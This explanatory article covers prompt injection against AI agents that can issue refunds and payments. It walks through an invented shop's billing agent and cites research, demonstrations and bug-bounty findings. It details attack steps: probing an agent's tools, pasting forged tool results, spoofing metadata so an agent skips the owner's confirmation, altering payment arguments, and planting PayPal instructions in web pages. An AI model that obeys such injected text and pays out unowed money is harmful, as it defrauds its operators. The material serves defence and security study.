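# Prompt injection that leads to API abuse in AI agents: refunds, payments and account changes

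## How an AI agent comes to control refunds and payments

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call, reads the results and continues until the task is done. Companies use agents to answer customers, and some let the agent itself issue refunds, change bookings or make payments through a business API, the programming interface that carries out these operations. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that leads the model away from its operator's instructions. If the agent has a refund tool, the attack can result in a refund the company did not owe.

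Payment companies such as PayPal and Stripe offer ready-made tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. PayPal offers developers a tool for refunding payments already collected. Stripe's documentation page *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists tools that let an agent send money, create refunds and cancel subscriptions, and marks the first two as needing a person's confirmation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world.

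The example throughout is an invented shop. Its billing agent talks to customers in a chat window and has three tools. `find_order` returns an order's status, `get_payment` returns the order's payment details, and `issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination)` sends money back. The words in brackets are the tool's arguments, the values the agent must supply when it calls the tool. Under the shop's rule, a refund is due only when an order is still undelivered after 14 days. One customer's 80-dollar order arrived on time, so the shop owes her nothing, but she wants the money back anyway.

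### The tool-call loop

The model has no direct connection to the shop's systems, so it works through a loop that OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides into five steps.

The shop's software first sends the model one long text. It contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which here include the 14-day rule), the tool schemas, which describe each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and then the customer's message. According to OpenAI, the schemas go into the system message itself, in a syntax the model was trained on, and count toward the limit on how much text the model can process at once.

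Next the model emits a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If a customer asks about her order, the call might be `find_order` with the order number filled in. The call has no effect on the shop's systems until ordinary software reads it and runs the matching function against the business API. The software then adds the result to the conversation, usually as a plain string, and sends everything back to the model, which either answers the customer or emits another call. This loop repeats as often as the task requires.

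For the 80-dollar order, `find_order` returns a delivery date well within the 14 days. A model that follows the system prompt tells the customer that no refund is due and does not call `issue_refund`.

That refusal depends on an instruction written in English. OpenAI advises developers to use the system prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each function, and the software between the model and the API need not contain the rule. That software may check the form of a call, and OpenAI's strict mode makes the arguments fit the schema, but an $80 refund on a real order number to a valid card is well formed even if the rule forbids it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) similarly notes that a schema can reject a malformed payout account number but cannot determine whether a well-formed one belongs to someone who may receive the money.

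The builder partly controls how many of a function's arguments the model fills in. OpenAI suggests leaving out any argument that the software already knows. Its example is a refund function with no `order_id`, because the code supplies the order the customer picked from an earlier menu. If a shop's code set both the order and the destination this way, the model could not refund somebody else's order or send the money to a stranger's card, though it would still choose whether to request the refund.

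### Instructions and data in one text

By the time that choice comes up, the model has been given text from several sources. The shop wrote the system prompt and the schemas, and the customer wrote her message. Tool results can contain words from almost anybody, since an order record may include a note typed at checkout and an inbox may contain messages from strangers. Only the shop should set the rules, but the model processes all the text as a single stream of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next.

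In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent boundary. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that good practice eliminates SQL injection.

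Developers put markers around each piece of text to identify it as system prompt, user message or tool output, and they train the model to give the system prompt the most authority and to treat tool output only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much these markers affect the way the model represents text internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each type of marker and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same every time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' messages in the markers for tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave the messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being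 user text, and at most 20 per cent of being tool output, because the models identified the text by how it sounded rather than by its markers.

The misreading also correlated with what the agents did. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues planted a command in a web page telling an agent to send out a secret file. The agent sent the file 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it registered most strongly. Their classifiers also showed that text registered less as system prompt the further down it appeared, whatever its label. This is a problem for a shop that puts its refund rule at the end of a long page of instructions. The four models tested were of moderate size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ. A model may also refuse a command that it takes for user text, because training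 can teach it to recognise requests that look like known attacks, though a new phrasing can get past this training.

An attacker can get text into the stream in two ways. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the agent that override or distort the operator's. The shop's customer could do this in the chat window by claiming an authority she does not have or by pasting in a forged tool result, which the model mistakes for the output of a real tool. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions reach the agent inside data it reads, such as an email, a web page or a payment description. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described indirect injection when most people assumed that attackers would type to the model themselves, and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems.

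At the shop, an indirect injection could sit in the delivery note that `find_order` returns with the order. An innocent employee who asked the agent to work through the day's complaints could then set off the attack without reading the note. The shop may also find it harder to hold the attacker responsible, because the author of a planted email may not have an account and order number as a customer in the chat window does.

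### Whose credentials the API receives

When the shop's software runs `issue_refund`, it sends the business API a request with a credential that often belongs to the agent. A typical setup is one service key that can act on every customer's account. OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes this pattern in its risk list under excessive agency, which means that an agent has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an extension that is built to serve one user but reaches other systems through a generic, highly privileged identity. In the 2026 edition of the list, which it weighed against a large body of incident data, OWASP (2026) moves excessive agency up to third place.

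A key of this sort works for whoever presents it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service receiving a call cannot tell whether the operator intended it or an injected instruction produced it, because the key is valid either way. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users*, from a company that sells identity products for this purpose, adds that permissions usually cover a whole resource, such as all writing to the billing system, when the task needs only something like refunds under 50 dollars. Afterwards, the log shows little more than that the service account made the call. MCP can broaden the agent's access further. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent which has authenticated itself to an MCP server gains every tool on that server, with no separate check for each, so the same authentication that lets the shop's agent look up an order also lets it pay out money.

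Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Such a program has legitimate authority, which someone without that authority induces it to misuse. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the engineers had given it permission to write in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

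Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it to write in the directory, and no way to keep them apart. He favoured capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user could then pass the compiler only files that the user was entitled to write. David C is less hopeful about language models and calls them "inherently confusable". A model can mix up two authorities, as Hardy's compiler did, but it can also mistake a file name for an order from its owner, which the compiler never did.

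*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused-deputy attack formally for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The attack occurs when an action reaches a target such that (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent acts on its own permission where it should have acted on the user's. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which may open it, answers. The shop's customer fits the formula because she cannot issue refunds and the agent can. Her case is harder to judge than the salary request because the shop gave the agent this power so that it could refund customers who ask, and whether a customer should get the money depends on a delivery date, which R does not include.

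Better credentials are available. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a token exchange in which the agent obtains a token for the user, then exchanges it for a second, signed token that names both the user and the agent. An API that receives this token can refuse to let one customer's conversation touch another customer's order, and the log will record who made the request. Stripe is moving partly in this direction. From December 2026, its MCP server will refuse full-access secret keys, and an agent will need either an authorisation that a user grants and can revoke, or an agent key with its own permissions. A shop that needs its agent to refund any customer will still have to give it a key with that power. A token that names the right customer also would not prevent the loss of the 80 dollars, because the order belongs to that customer.

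### Two routes to the money, and four parties in the way

An attacker can obtain an unauthorised refund by getting the agent's model to emit `issue_refund`. The shop's software then executes the call with the shop's own key, and the business API receives what looks like routine traffic from a trusted client. According to David C, the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, training material from a company that sells software for testing web security, tells developers to treat any API they give to a model as publicly accessible.

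In the other route, the attacker questions or observes the agent only to learn its tools, rules and data formats, and then sends requests directly to the business API. OpenAI sensibly recommends writing tool descriptions so clear that an intern could use the function from them alone, but if such a schema leaks, it also shows an outsider how to use the function. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map schemas and guardrails before they attack; Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells a firewall for AI applications. For the attack to work, the API must also accept the request, either because it checks too little or because the attacker has obtained a credential.

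Four parties could stop the refund. The model's developer could train the model to recognise the attack and refuse to make the call. The agent's builder could use per-call authorisation, in which software examines each call, including the actual order, amount and destination, before running it. Neither measure can stop a request that bypasses the agent. The owner of the business API, which may be the shop itself or a payment company, could check every request against its own records, however it arrived. The person whose money is at stake, such as the shopkeeper here or the account holder in a banking app, could insist on approving each payment before it is sent.

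## The steps of the attack, from first questions to payout

The customer who wants her 80 dollars back can begin with ordinary customer questions, such as what the agent can do, when it gives refunds and what information it gets when it looks up her order. Security researchers call this stage reconnaissance. The answers help her write a message that looks like a routine request to the shop, which makes the agent more likely to call `issue_refund`.

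### Reconnaissance

PortSwigger teaches testers to list everything that feeds text to the model and then work out which data and APIs the model can reach. A tester can ask the model which APIs it has, then ask for details of any that look interesting. If the model declines, PortSwigger suggests asking again with misleading context, such as a claim to be the model's developer.

Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, shows what an attacker would want to learn from such questions. The target is Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that can search for and book flights, take and refund payments, and send email. The attacker wants a confirmed flight without paying for it. Amit works at Akamai, whose firewall for AI applications is meant to detect such attacks.

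The attacker first reconstructs several of Varda's instructions by making borderline requests and noting how it words its refusals. One instruction forbids confirming a booking unless there is a successful payment on record, so the attacker has to make it look as if someone has paid.

The attacker asks further questions to learn the names of Varda's tools and their arguments. The booking tool requires an identifier for a current flight offer and a payment identifier, which normally comes only from the payment tool. The attacker therefore has to invent a payment identifier that looks real. To see a real one, the attacker makes an ordinary test booking, pays for it, and asks Varda to show the payment tool's output. The output has six fields, including an approval status, the last four digits of the card and an amount that exactly matches the fare. Because flight offers expire, the attacker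 must then find a flight, forge its payment and book it in one session.

Real assistants readily answer some of these questions. In an earlier survey, Akamai put single, simple questions to public chat assistants on more than 170 websites. The assistants answered 85 per cent of the questions about their capabilities and 40 per cent of those about what they were not allowed to do. When asked whether they could act through connected systems, 45 per cent answered, and 24 per cent of those answers (about 11 per cent of all replies) were a direct yes. Akamai also asked a smaller group to list their tools, and half produced something like a list.

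A model can invent a tool it does not have, so an attacker also needs to know how reliable such a list is. In the SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025), Michael Samson tested this on agents whose tools he knew. His program uses a second language model to question an agent, first about its general capabilities and then about the functions behind each one. It found both banking functions of a deliberately vulnerable practice agent in 19 of 20 runs, and it reported no functions in all 20 runs against a version with no tools. When Samson added a set of Gmail tools, the program found the first nine functions in every run but found the last function in only 45 per cent of runs. He attributes this to his limit of five rounds of questioning. A commercial agent would probably answer less freely than this practice agent.

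The shop's customer has an advantage over an outsider because she has a real order and can ask the agent to look it up. If the agent shows her the raw record, she learns how `find_order` formats a delivery date.

### Forged tool results

At Varda, the attacker finds a flight that costs $602.24 and pastes two pieces of text into the chat. One imitates the payment tool's output, with the right amount and an invented payment identifier. The other imitates a reply from Varda that acknowledges the payment and announces the booking. The attacker then asks for the ticket and gives a passenger's details. The conversation now appears to contain an approved payment and what looks like the model's own decision to go ahead, so the model calls the booking tool. The flights server receives a real offer and a payment identifier in the right format, and it confirms the booking without looking up the identifier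 in the payment records.

Amit explains that the model cannot tell its own earlier output from text that the attacker supplies. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely more on a text's style than on its markers, which also suggests why copying the format exactly helps the attacker. Because Varda is fictional, the walk-through shows how the steps fit together but not how often a current model would accept the forgery.

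An attacker can plant false text in one field of an otherwise genuine tool result. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells a banking agent to transfer money only if the account holds more than $5,000. The tool correctly returns a balance of $100, but a description field in the same result contains text that contradicts it. If the model relies on the description, it makes the transfer, and anyone who looks only at the call would think the agent had done what its user asked.

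The researchers call such tasks context-dependent, because the agent cannot choose its next step until it has read something. None of the five existing prompt injection benchmarks they examined tested these tasks. The shop's refund decision is context-dependent because it depends entirely on the delivery date that `find_order` returns. The customer could paste in a fake version of that result that leaves out the delivery date. She could also have typed a note at checkout claiming that the carrier lost the parcel, and `find_order` would later return that note alongside the real date.

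### Switched tools and altered arguments

An attacker can also get the agent to use a tool that its task doesn't require. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks a banking agent to check that a refund has arrived and then move the same amount into savings. Text planted in the transaction data leads the agent to pay a bill instead. At the shop, an employee might ask the agent only for the status of several orders, and a planted delivery note might lead it to call `issue_refund` as well. This can happen only if the agent can call `issue_refund` during a task that needs only `find_order`.

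In other attacks, the agent uses the right tool with a wrong value. Wang and colleagues describe a user who wants to pay a coworker half the cost of a team dinner. The attacker plants an entry that "corrects" the price, and the agent transfers half of the false total. In a related case, the user wants to send a rebate to the client who made the largest payment. The attacker plants text claiming that the earlier records are corrupt and that the attacker is the highest payer, so the agent sends the rebate to the attacker.

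Neither of these attacks has to give the agent a new task, because the user has already asked for a payment and the agent must get the amount or the recipient from the data it reads. Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping data from acting as commands is not enough, because false data can cause the harm by itself. They tested several defences on 200 simulated tasks, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two defences that act on the agent's tool calls, Progent and Melon, nearly eliminated tool switching but made little difference to altered arguments, since a payment to the wrong account still uses a permitted tool.

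At the shop, the arguments worth altering are `order_id` and `destination`. The customer's own order does not qualify for a refund, but someone else's might. Suppose she gives the agent the number of an order that is 20 days late and asks for the refund to go to her own card. `find_order` correctly reports that the order has not arrived, so the request meets the 14-day rule without any forgery. The attack depends on whether she can get such an order number and whether the shop lets her use it.

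### Chains of harmless tools

Amit suggests imagining that one has access to every tool on an agent's list and asking which calls would be useful together. A shop that reviews its tools one at a time can miss these combinations.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a fourth tool, which lets customers report a mistake in an order's delivery status. The tool moves no money, so the shop might see little reason to restrict it. The customer reports that her parcel never arrived, and the tool changes the record. `find_order` now returns the order as undelivered, and once 14 days have passed since she placed it, the model correctly applies the rule and refunds 80 dollars. A check against the shop's own records would not stop the refund, because the customer has changed them.

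An attacker who never talks to the agent can also combine its tools. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examines what happens when a builder installs a malicious tool alongside legitimate ones. The attacker writes the malicious tool's description so that its output looks useful for one of the legitimate tools. In one example, the legitimate tool finds financial news but requires a company's stock ticker symbol, and the malicious tool is described as converting company names into tickers. The agent calls the malicious tool first and passes its answer to the legitimate one.

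The researchers tested 66 real tools from two popular collections, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For 50 of them, they could get the agent to run a malicious tool immediately before or after the real one. They could collect data through 48 of the tools and falsify the data going into or out of 45. In one run, the malicious tool replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's, which could lead a trading agent to place the wrong order.

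Li and colleagues counted a tool as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so the 75 per cent is not a success rate per attempt. It also does not measure how often a customer's message would work, because the attacker in this study had already placed a tool inside the agent. A shop that installs tools from public collections runs a similar risk. For example, a malicious tool that offered to format currency could change an amount passed from `get_payment` to `issue_refund`.

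Longer chains give the agent more chances to make a mistake. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in web pages for an agent to send a secret key to an outside server. When the instructions were to send the key in a single request, a request reached the server in 97 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the instructions' position in the page. That share fell by 17 to 37 percentage points when the key was to be sent in four pieces. The researchers used a small model with about 7 billion parameters and expect models with better reasoning to follow multi-step instructions more easily.

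### Ordinary web flaws reached through an agent

Sometimes the attacker uses the agent only to relay an ordinary web attack to an API they cannot contact directly. PortSwigger compares this to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server send requests to other systems behind it. PortSwigger advises testers to try classic web attacks on every API the model can reach, including those that look harmless.

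SQL injection is one of these attacks. `find_order` looks up an order number in the shop's database. If its code pastes the number straight into a database command, the customer can attack the database by giving the agent an order number with extra commands attached. The model copies the text into the `order_id` argument, the shop's software passes it on, and the database runs the commands. The developer may have left out the usual protection because they expected only the shop's own agent to call this function. PortSwigger gives a similar example in which an attacker might use an API that takes a file name to read files outside the intended folder.

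An agent can also give a customer access to somebody else's records. Kroll's *LLM Risks* (2024) describes a document storage site whose model can open every user's files. Only an instruction in its prompt limits it to the current user's files, and a successful injection removes that limit. The equivalent at the shop would be `get_payment` returning the payment details for any order number the customer supplies.

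The SANS Institute's practice banking agent has a related weakness, which its developers included on purpose. The agent calls a tool, `get_current_user`, to find out which user it is serving, so an attacker who can forge a tool result might pose as another customer. The user's identity should be established outside the agent. If the shop's software took the customer's identity from her login and attached it to every call, nothing she typed could change it.

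An attacker may also be able to write to a field that should be read-only. Kroll describes a model that searches a database through an account that can also change it, although the prompt forbids changes. If `find_order` used such an account, the customer might be able to delete the delivery date from her order, and the agent would then find that a refund was due. In another of Kroll's examples, the model invites new users through an internal API that can also delete users and change their roles.

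These examples are hypothetical, and Kroll sells security testing. It also reports that 92 per cent of its AI security assessments found a prompt injection vulnerability, but that figure does not measure how many of those systems also had an ordinary web flaw. Unlike prompt injection, the web flaws have reliable fixes: parameterised queries, read-only database accounts, and checks on who owns a record.

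### Calling the API without the agent

A customer who has learned that the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination may try to call the business API directly. She still needs the API's address, which the tool's name may not reveal, and a credential the API will accept. The API may also use different names for the same values.

Attackers look for such addresses. *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning for Your AI Deployments and Middleware*, from the AI agent security vendor Zenity Labs, reports that they often focus more on the software that routes and runs tool calls than on the prompts. Services that a company believes are internal can be exposed to the internet by a misconfigured gateway or by temporary test access that someone forgot to remove.

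If the developers assumed that only the agent would call the API, the API may not require a credential. PortSwigger therefore advises developers to require authentication for every call. An API that accepts customers' own logins can identify which customer is calling, but it must also check whether that customer is allowed to issue refunds. Without that check, an attacker can issue a refund using an ordinary customer account.

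The agent's service key would give the attacker much more, since it may work for every customer's orders. In a well-built system, the software adds this key after the model emits a tool call, so the key is never in the model's context and asking the model for it would achieve nothing. Some builders may still put a key in the system prompt or let one appear in a tool result. In the experiments by Lan and colleagues, the key was in the model's context. When the planted instructions asked for it in a single request, the first request to the attacker's server contained secret data in 97 per cent of runs. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the system prompt contained little besides the format for tool calls and had no guidance about ignoring instructions in web pages.

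### The 80-dollar refund, step by step

The table follows the customer as she uses a forged tool result to get a refund for her own order.

| Step | What it gives her | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| She asks when the shop gives refunds | The 14-day rule | The agent explains the rule, or the shop publishes it |
| She asks what the agent can do | The refund tool and its arguments | The agent describes its tools |
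| She asks to see her order record | The format of a `find_order` result | The agent shows her the tool's output |
| She pastes in a forged result with no delivery date | An order that seems to qualify | The model accepts her text as a tool result and does not rely on the real delivery date |
| She asks for the refund | A call to `issue_refund` for 80 dollars | The agent has this tool, and the model does not refuse |
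| The shop's software handles the call | A request to the business API with the shop's key | The software does not check the delivery date or wait for a person's approval |
| The business API handles the request | An accepted refund | The API accepts the key and does not check the delivery record |
| The payment goes through | 80 dollars on her card | Nobody cancels the payment in time |

The attacker can skip the reconnaissance. The refund rule may be on the shop's website, and the model already has the tool schemas, so it can turn a plain-English request into a correctly formatted call. A rough imitation of an order record might be good enough. But once she has pasted in the forged record, every remaining condition must hold for the money to reach her.

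The forgery can easily fail if the model calls `find_order` again, because the real result will contain the delivery date. In Amit's attack, the fake reply from Varda made another call less likely by suggesting that the agent had already checked the payment and decided to continue.

The conditions in the table would be different for other attacks. If the customer used somebody else's late order, it would pass a check of the delivery date, and the shop would need to notice that the order was not hers. If she sent the request straight to the business API, she would bypass the model and the agent's software, but she would have to supply a credential herself.

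### The dispute over secrecy

Since reconnaissance makes an attack easier, a shop might try to hide its tool names, data formats and rules. Amit gives some support to this idea when he compares a generic injection to typing random database characters into a web form, with a similarly low chance of success. In *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, Capitella describes a similar result at the security company WithSecure, from a demonstration app that passes each request through several model calls. Generic injections failed between stages, but one written for the expected formats got through.

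Lan and colleagues argue that many injections don't require the attacker to know the agent's tools or their formats. In ordinary server-side request forgery, the attacker has to specify the request the server will send. An agent's model is already given its tools and their formats, so the attacker can describe the desired result in plain language and leave the details to the model. The same text may work on agents with quite different tools.

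The experiments support this for the kind of action they tested. The agent only had to send a web request, which many agents can do, and no business rule restricted it. A refund is harder to obtain because the attacker also has to make it look justified. That requires some knowledge of the shop's refund rules, but shops commonly publish them, and honest customers need to know them too.

Hiding the tools is also difficult. PayPal and Stripe describe theirs in public documentation, and anybody can look through the public MCP repositories. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* lists other places where attackers can find agents and their capabilities, including registries, search indexes and metadata. Even a private tool has to appear in the model's context before the model can use it. Questioning the agent tested at the SANS Institute revealed its Gmail tools, even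 though it had no written instructions about them. Varda's interface did not display the identifiers of flight offers, but the attacker got one by asking for it.

How much secrecy helps the shop depends on how the attacker reaches the agent. A customer can try something in the chat window, read the refusal and try again, so hidden details may delay her by only a few messages. Those extra messages give the shop a chance to notice her, an argument Akamai makes for its own product, which looks for such questioning. An attacker who plants instructions in an email usually gets no reply and must guess what the shop has hidden, unless he first opens an account and practises on the same agent. If the shop uses Stripe's standard refund tool, he can read about it in Stripe's documentation.

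## What has been demonstrated and what has happened

Researchers have carried out the refund attack described above on a working agent for a fictional shop. Most of the public evidence comes from test systems like this one. Researchers have also found flaws in products that customers were using, and security companies have found web pages written to make visiting agents send payments. Confirmed thefts are rarer, and the two clearest involved Instagram accounts and cryptocurrency. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using prompt injection to get a refund from a company's deployed agent.

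### Agents built to be attacked

The earliest of these tests closely resembles the 80-dollar refund. *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (Pilkey, 2023) describes a chatbot that Donato Capitella of WithSecure built for a fictional online bookshop. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and could look up a customer's orders and refund those that had not arrived within two weeks.

Capitella wrote to the agent as a customer would and included forged tool results with false order dates. The agent then refunded orders that did not qualify.

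The test involved no real money, and Pilkey gives no success rate. The model also dates from 2023, so the test doesn't show how often the same trick would work now. WithSecure, which sells security consulting, recommended giving the agent fewer privileges, having a person oversee critical operations and keeping the final decision outside the model. It also suggested a message format that separates the user's words from other text, but warned that this was imperfect.

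In July 2025, three researchers at General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated a similar forgery using Stripe's tools. *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, a later account of their work, describes a business owner who connects the Claude Desktop app to two MCP servers. One reads the owner's iMessages, and the other can create coupons and issue refunds through the owner's Stripe account. An attacker needs only the number customers use to message the business.

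The researchers first sent a message asking for a $50,000 coupon. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the request as unusual and prompted the owner to confirm it. The researchers then studied the public source code of the iMessage server, which labels each message with its date, its sender and whether the owner sent it. They typed imitations of these labels into a single text message so that it looked like a conversation in which the owner had already approved the coupon. Claude created the coupon without prompting the owner, whose screen showed the action only as a log entry.

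The confirmation failed the second time because Claude itself decided when to ask for it. The direct remedy is to keep the server's labels separate from the message text, so a sender cannot forge them. According to *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, Andrew Bullen of Stripe cited the case in March 2026 when he presented Stripe's defence, a proxy that applies set policies to each tool call before it runs.

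The demonstration took no money from a merchant, and a coupon has value only when someone uses it for a purchase. rhavaeis announced the finding on a forum in *Claude Jailbroken to Mint Unlimited Stripe Coupons*, and one reader there complained that companies that announce such findings promote insecure set-ups to sell the remedy. The attack does require the owner to have connected a payment account to an inbox that anyone can write to.

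A builder can also create a problem by misunderstanding what a tool permits. For Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers built an AI travel agent with Copilot Studio, which lets people make agents without writing code. The agent could create, read and update reservations in a SharePoint file containing invented customers and card numbers. The researchers used the agent's ordinary chat interface. Tenable sells a product for finding weaknesses in AI systems.

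When the researchers asked the agent what tools it had, it refused to answer. They reworded the question as if it were part of the agent's instructions, and it listed every action with a description. They then asked for reservations 23 to 25, with no injection, and received the card details for all three. The researchers had given the agent a tool that returns one reservation at a time, expecting that to limit what a customer could see, but the agent called it three times and nothing checked whose reservations they were.

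The update tool was meant to let customers change details such as their travel dates, but it could also change the price. An injected instruction got the agent to reduce a $1,000 price to zero. That changed a value in a test file, and a real travel company might still have charged the correct price if its payment system kept a separate record. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to the fields it needs and splitting up data so that the agent can reach less of it.

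Google designed a more recent test to show an attack failing. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a returns agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that calculates refunds and records them in a database. A customer with a $149 order tells it to refund $10,000 and run code that would expose secret keys. Software outside the model checks the request and the tool call against fixed rules, including a limit on the amount, and can block the refund. Other software runs the agent's code in an isolated environment with no network access.

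Google recommends its own paid cloud services for the production version. The demonstration also uses an easy case, because the requested refund is 67 times the price of the order. A limit based on the order's value would not stop the customer at the invented shop, who wants back exactly what she paid.

### Flaws in live products

A flaw in a live product is stronger evidence than a successful attack on a test agent, because the researchers did not choose the live agent's tools and safeguards. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes such a flaw at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. It showed that an attacker could reach the bank's AI assistant by sending a customer €0.02. Vissers and Van hamme wrote the article for Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

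The attacker put instructions in the transfer's description, and the assistant read them when the customer later asked about recent transactions. It showed the customer a phishing message that looked like the bank asking them to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention the customer's real transactions, which would make it more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

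bunq already had guardrails, but the injection looked enough like normal transaction data to get past them. To fix the problem, Vissers and Van hamme discussed with bunq giving the model fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in its answers and monitoring its behaviour. They then tested bunq's changes and found that these resolved the vulnerability.

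In the demonstration, the assistant only produced a message, which the customer would still have had to fall for, and no money left the customer's account. The same injection could be more serious in an assistant with a payment tool, but the attacker would also have to get past any checks the bank applied to payments.

Other researchers have obtained customer data from deployed agents. *Pwn the Enterprise*, which presents 2025 work by the security vendor Zenity, reports finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Attackers could get vulnerable agents to reveal their tools and data through channels such as email. In one demonstration, which used a customer-service example that Microsoft had published, the researchers extracted the entire customer database from the agent. They received an $8,000 bounty, and the injection they used no longer works, though a differently worded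 one might. The demonstration did not produce a refund or payment.

In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reported a claim by Rein Security, a security software vendor, that an attacker could combine several vulnerabilities in a major retailer's shopping assistant to bypass its security controls. The claim is hard to check independently because the retailer is unnamed. It is evidence of a possible route into a live system, but not that anyone obtained free goods or a refund.

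*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes similar findings that earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes and benefits when firms pay for such research. The bounties suggest that firms took the flaws seriously, but the total does not show how many of the flaws involved money.

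Several of the attacks exploited the way support agents identify customers by email. In one, the attacker forged the victim's address as the sender and copied himself in, so the agent's reply about the victim's account also went to him. Another used the victim's automatic out-of-office reply. The attacker emailed the victim with an instruction in the subject line and forged the company's support address as the sender. The victim's mail system replied to that address and repeated the subject line, so the agent received the instruction in a genuine email from the victim.

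A third attack exploited the business API directly. The attacker used his own email address but added the victim's address in a part of it that mail systems ignore. The agent's software put the whole string into a request to the API, which looked up the victim's address and returned the victim's profile, even though the attacker had proved only his own identity. Taking the customer's identity from the login would prevent this.

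Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe a way to forge a tool result without typing it into the chat. The attacker uploaded a file as a profile picture and gave the agent that file's location in place of an offer number. The agent's tool then fetched the attacker's file as if it were a real offer. This gets around any defence that checks only whether a result came from a genuine tool, because a genuine tool fetched the file.

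One example of a refund attack uses a forged approval. An attacker sends a support email that quotes an earlier conversation with the company's staff, which he made up. The company's support software displays the quoted lines as separate messages from its own staff, and the agent takes them as permission to issue a $4,200 refund. The example uses a placeholder company called Acme, so it is not evidence that a real company paid the money.

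### Payment instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published reports on their searches for indirect injections on public web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages crawled each month, including blogs and forums but not social media. Forcepoint searched public websites for phrases common in injections.

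Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* analyses ten of Forcepoint's findings, two of which involve money. One page contains a hidden comment with a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the payment. The other uses hidden metadata to send agents to a Stripe donation page. Either would work only on an agent that could make payments, such as one controlling a browser with saved payment details. Forcepoint sells software that blocks these pages.

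Sewani argues that the detail in the PayPal instructions shows that their author meant an agent to carry them out immediately. That may be right, but Sewani does not identify an agent that followed the instructions or anyone who lost money.

Other pages in the collection instruct the model to write a poem about corn or to keep inserting the word "cows". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the ten as fairly innocuous. Some may be jokes or protests by site owners who dislike AI systems reading their pages. Others are clearly dangerous, including an instruction to delete files.

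Counting these pages is difficult because security articles quote the same phrases that attackers use. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, opens its report on web injections by asking AI agents not to follow the examples. A phrase search will also miss injections that avoid the usual wording, as the one at bunq did.

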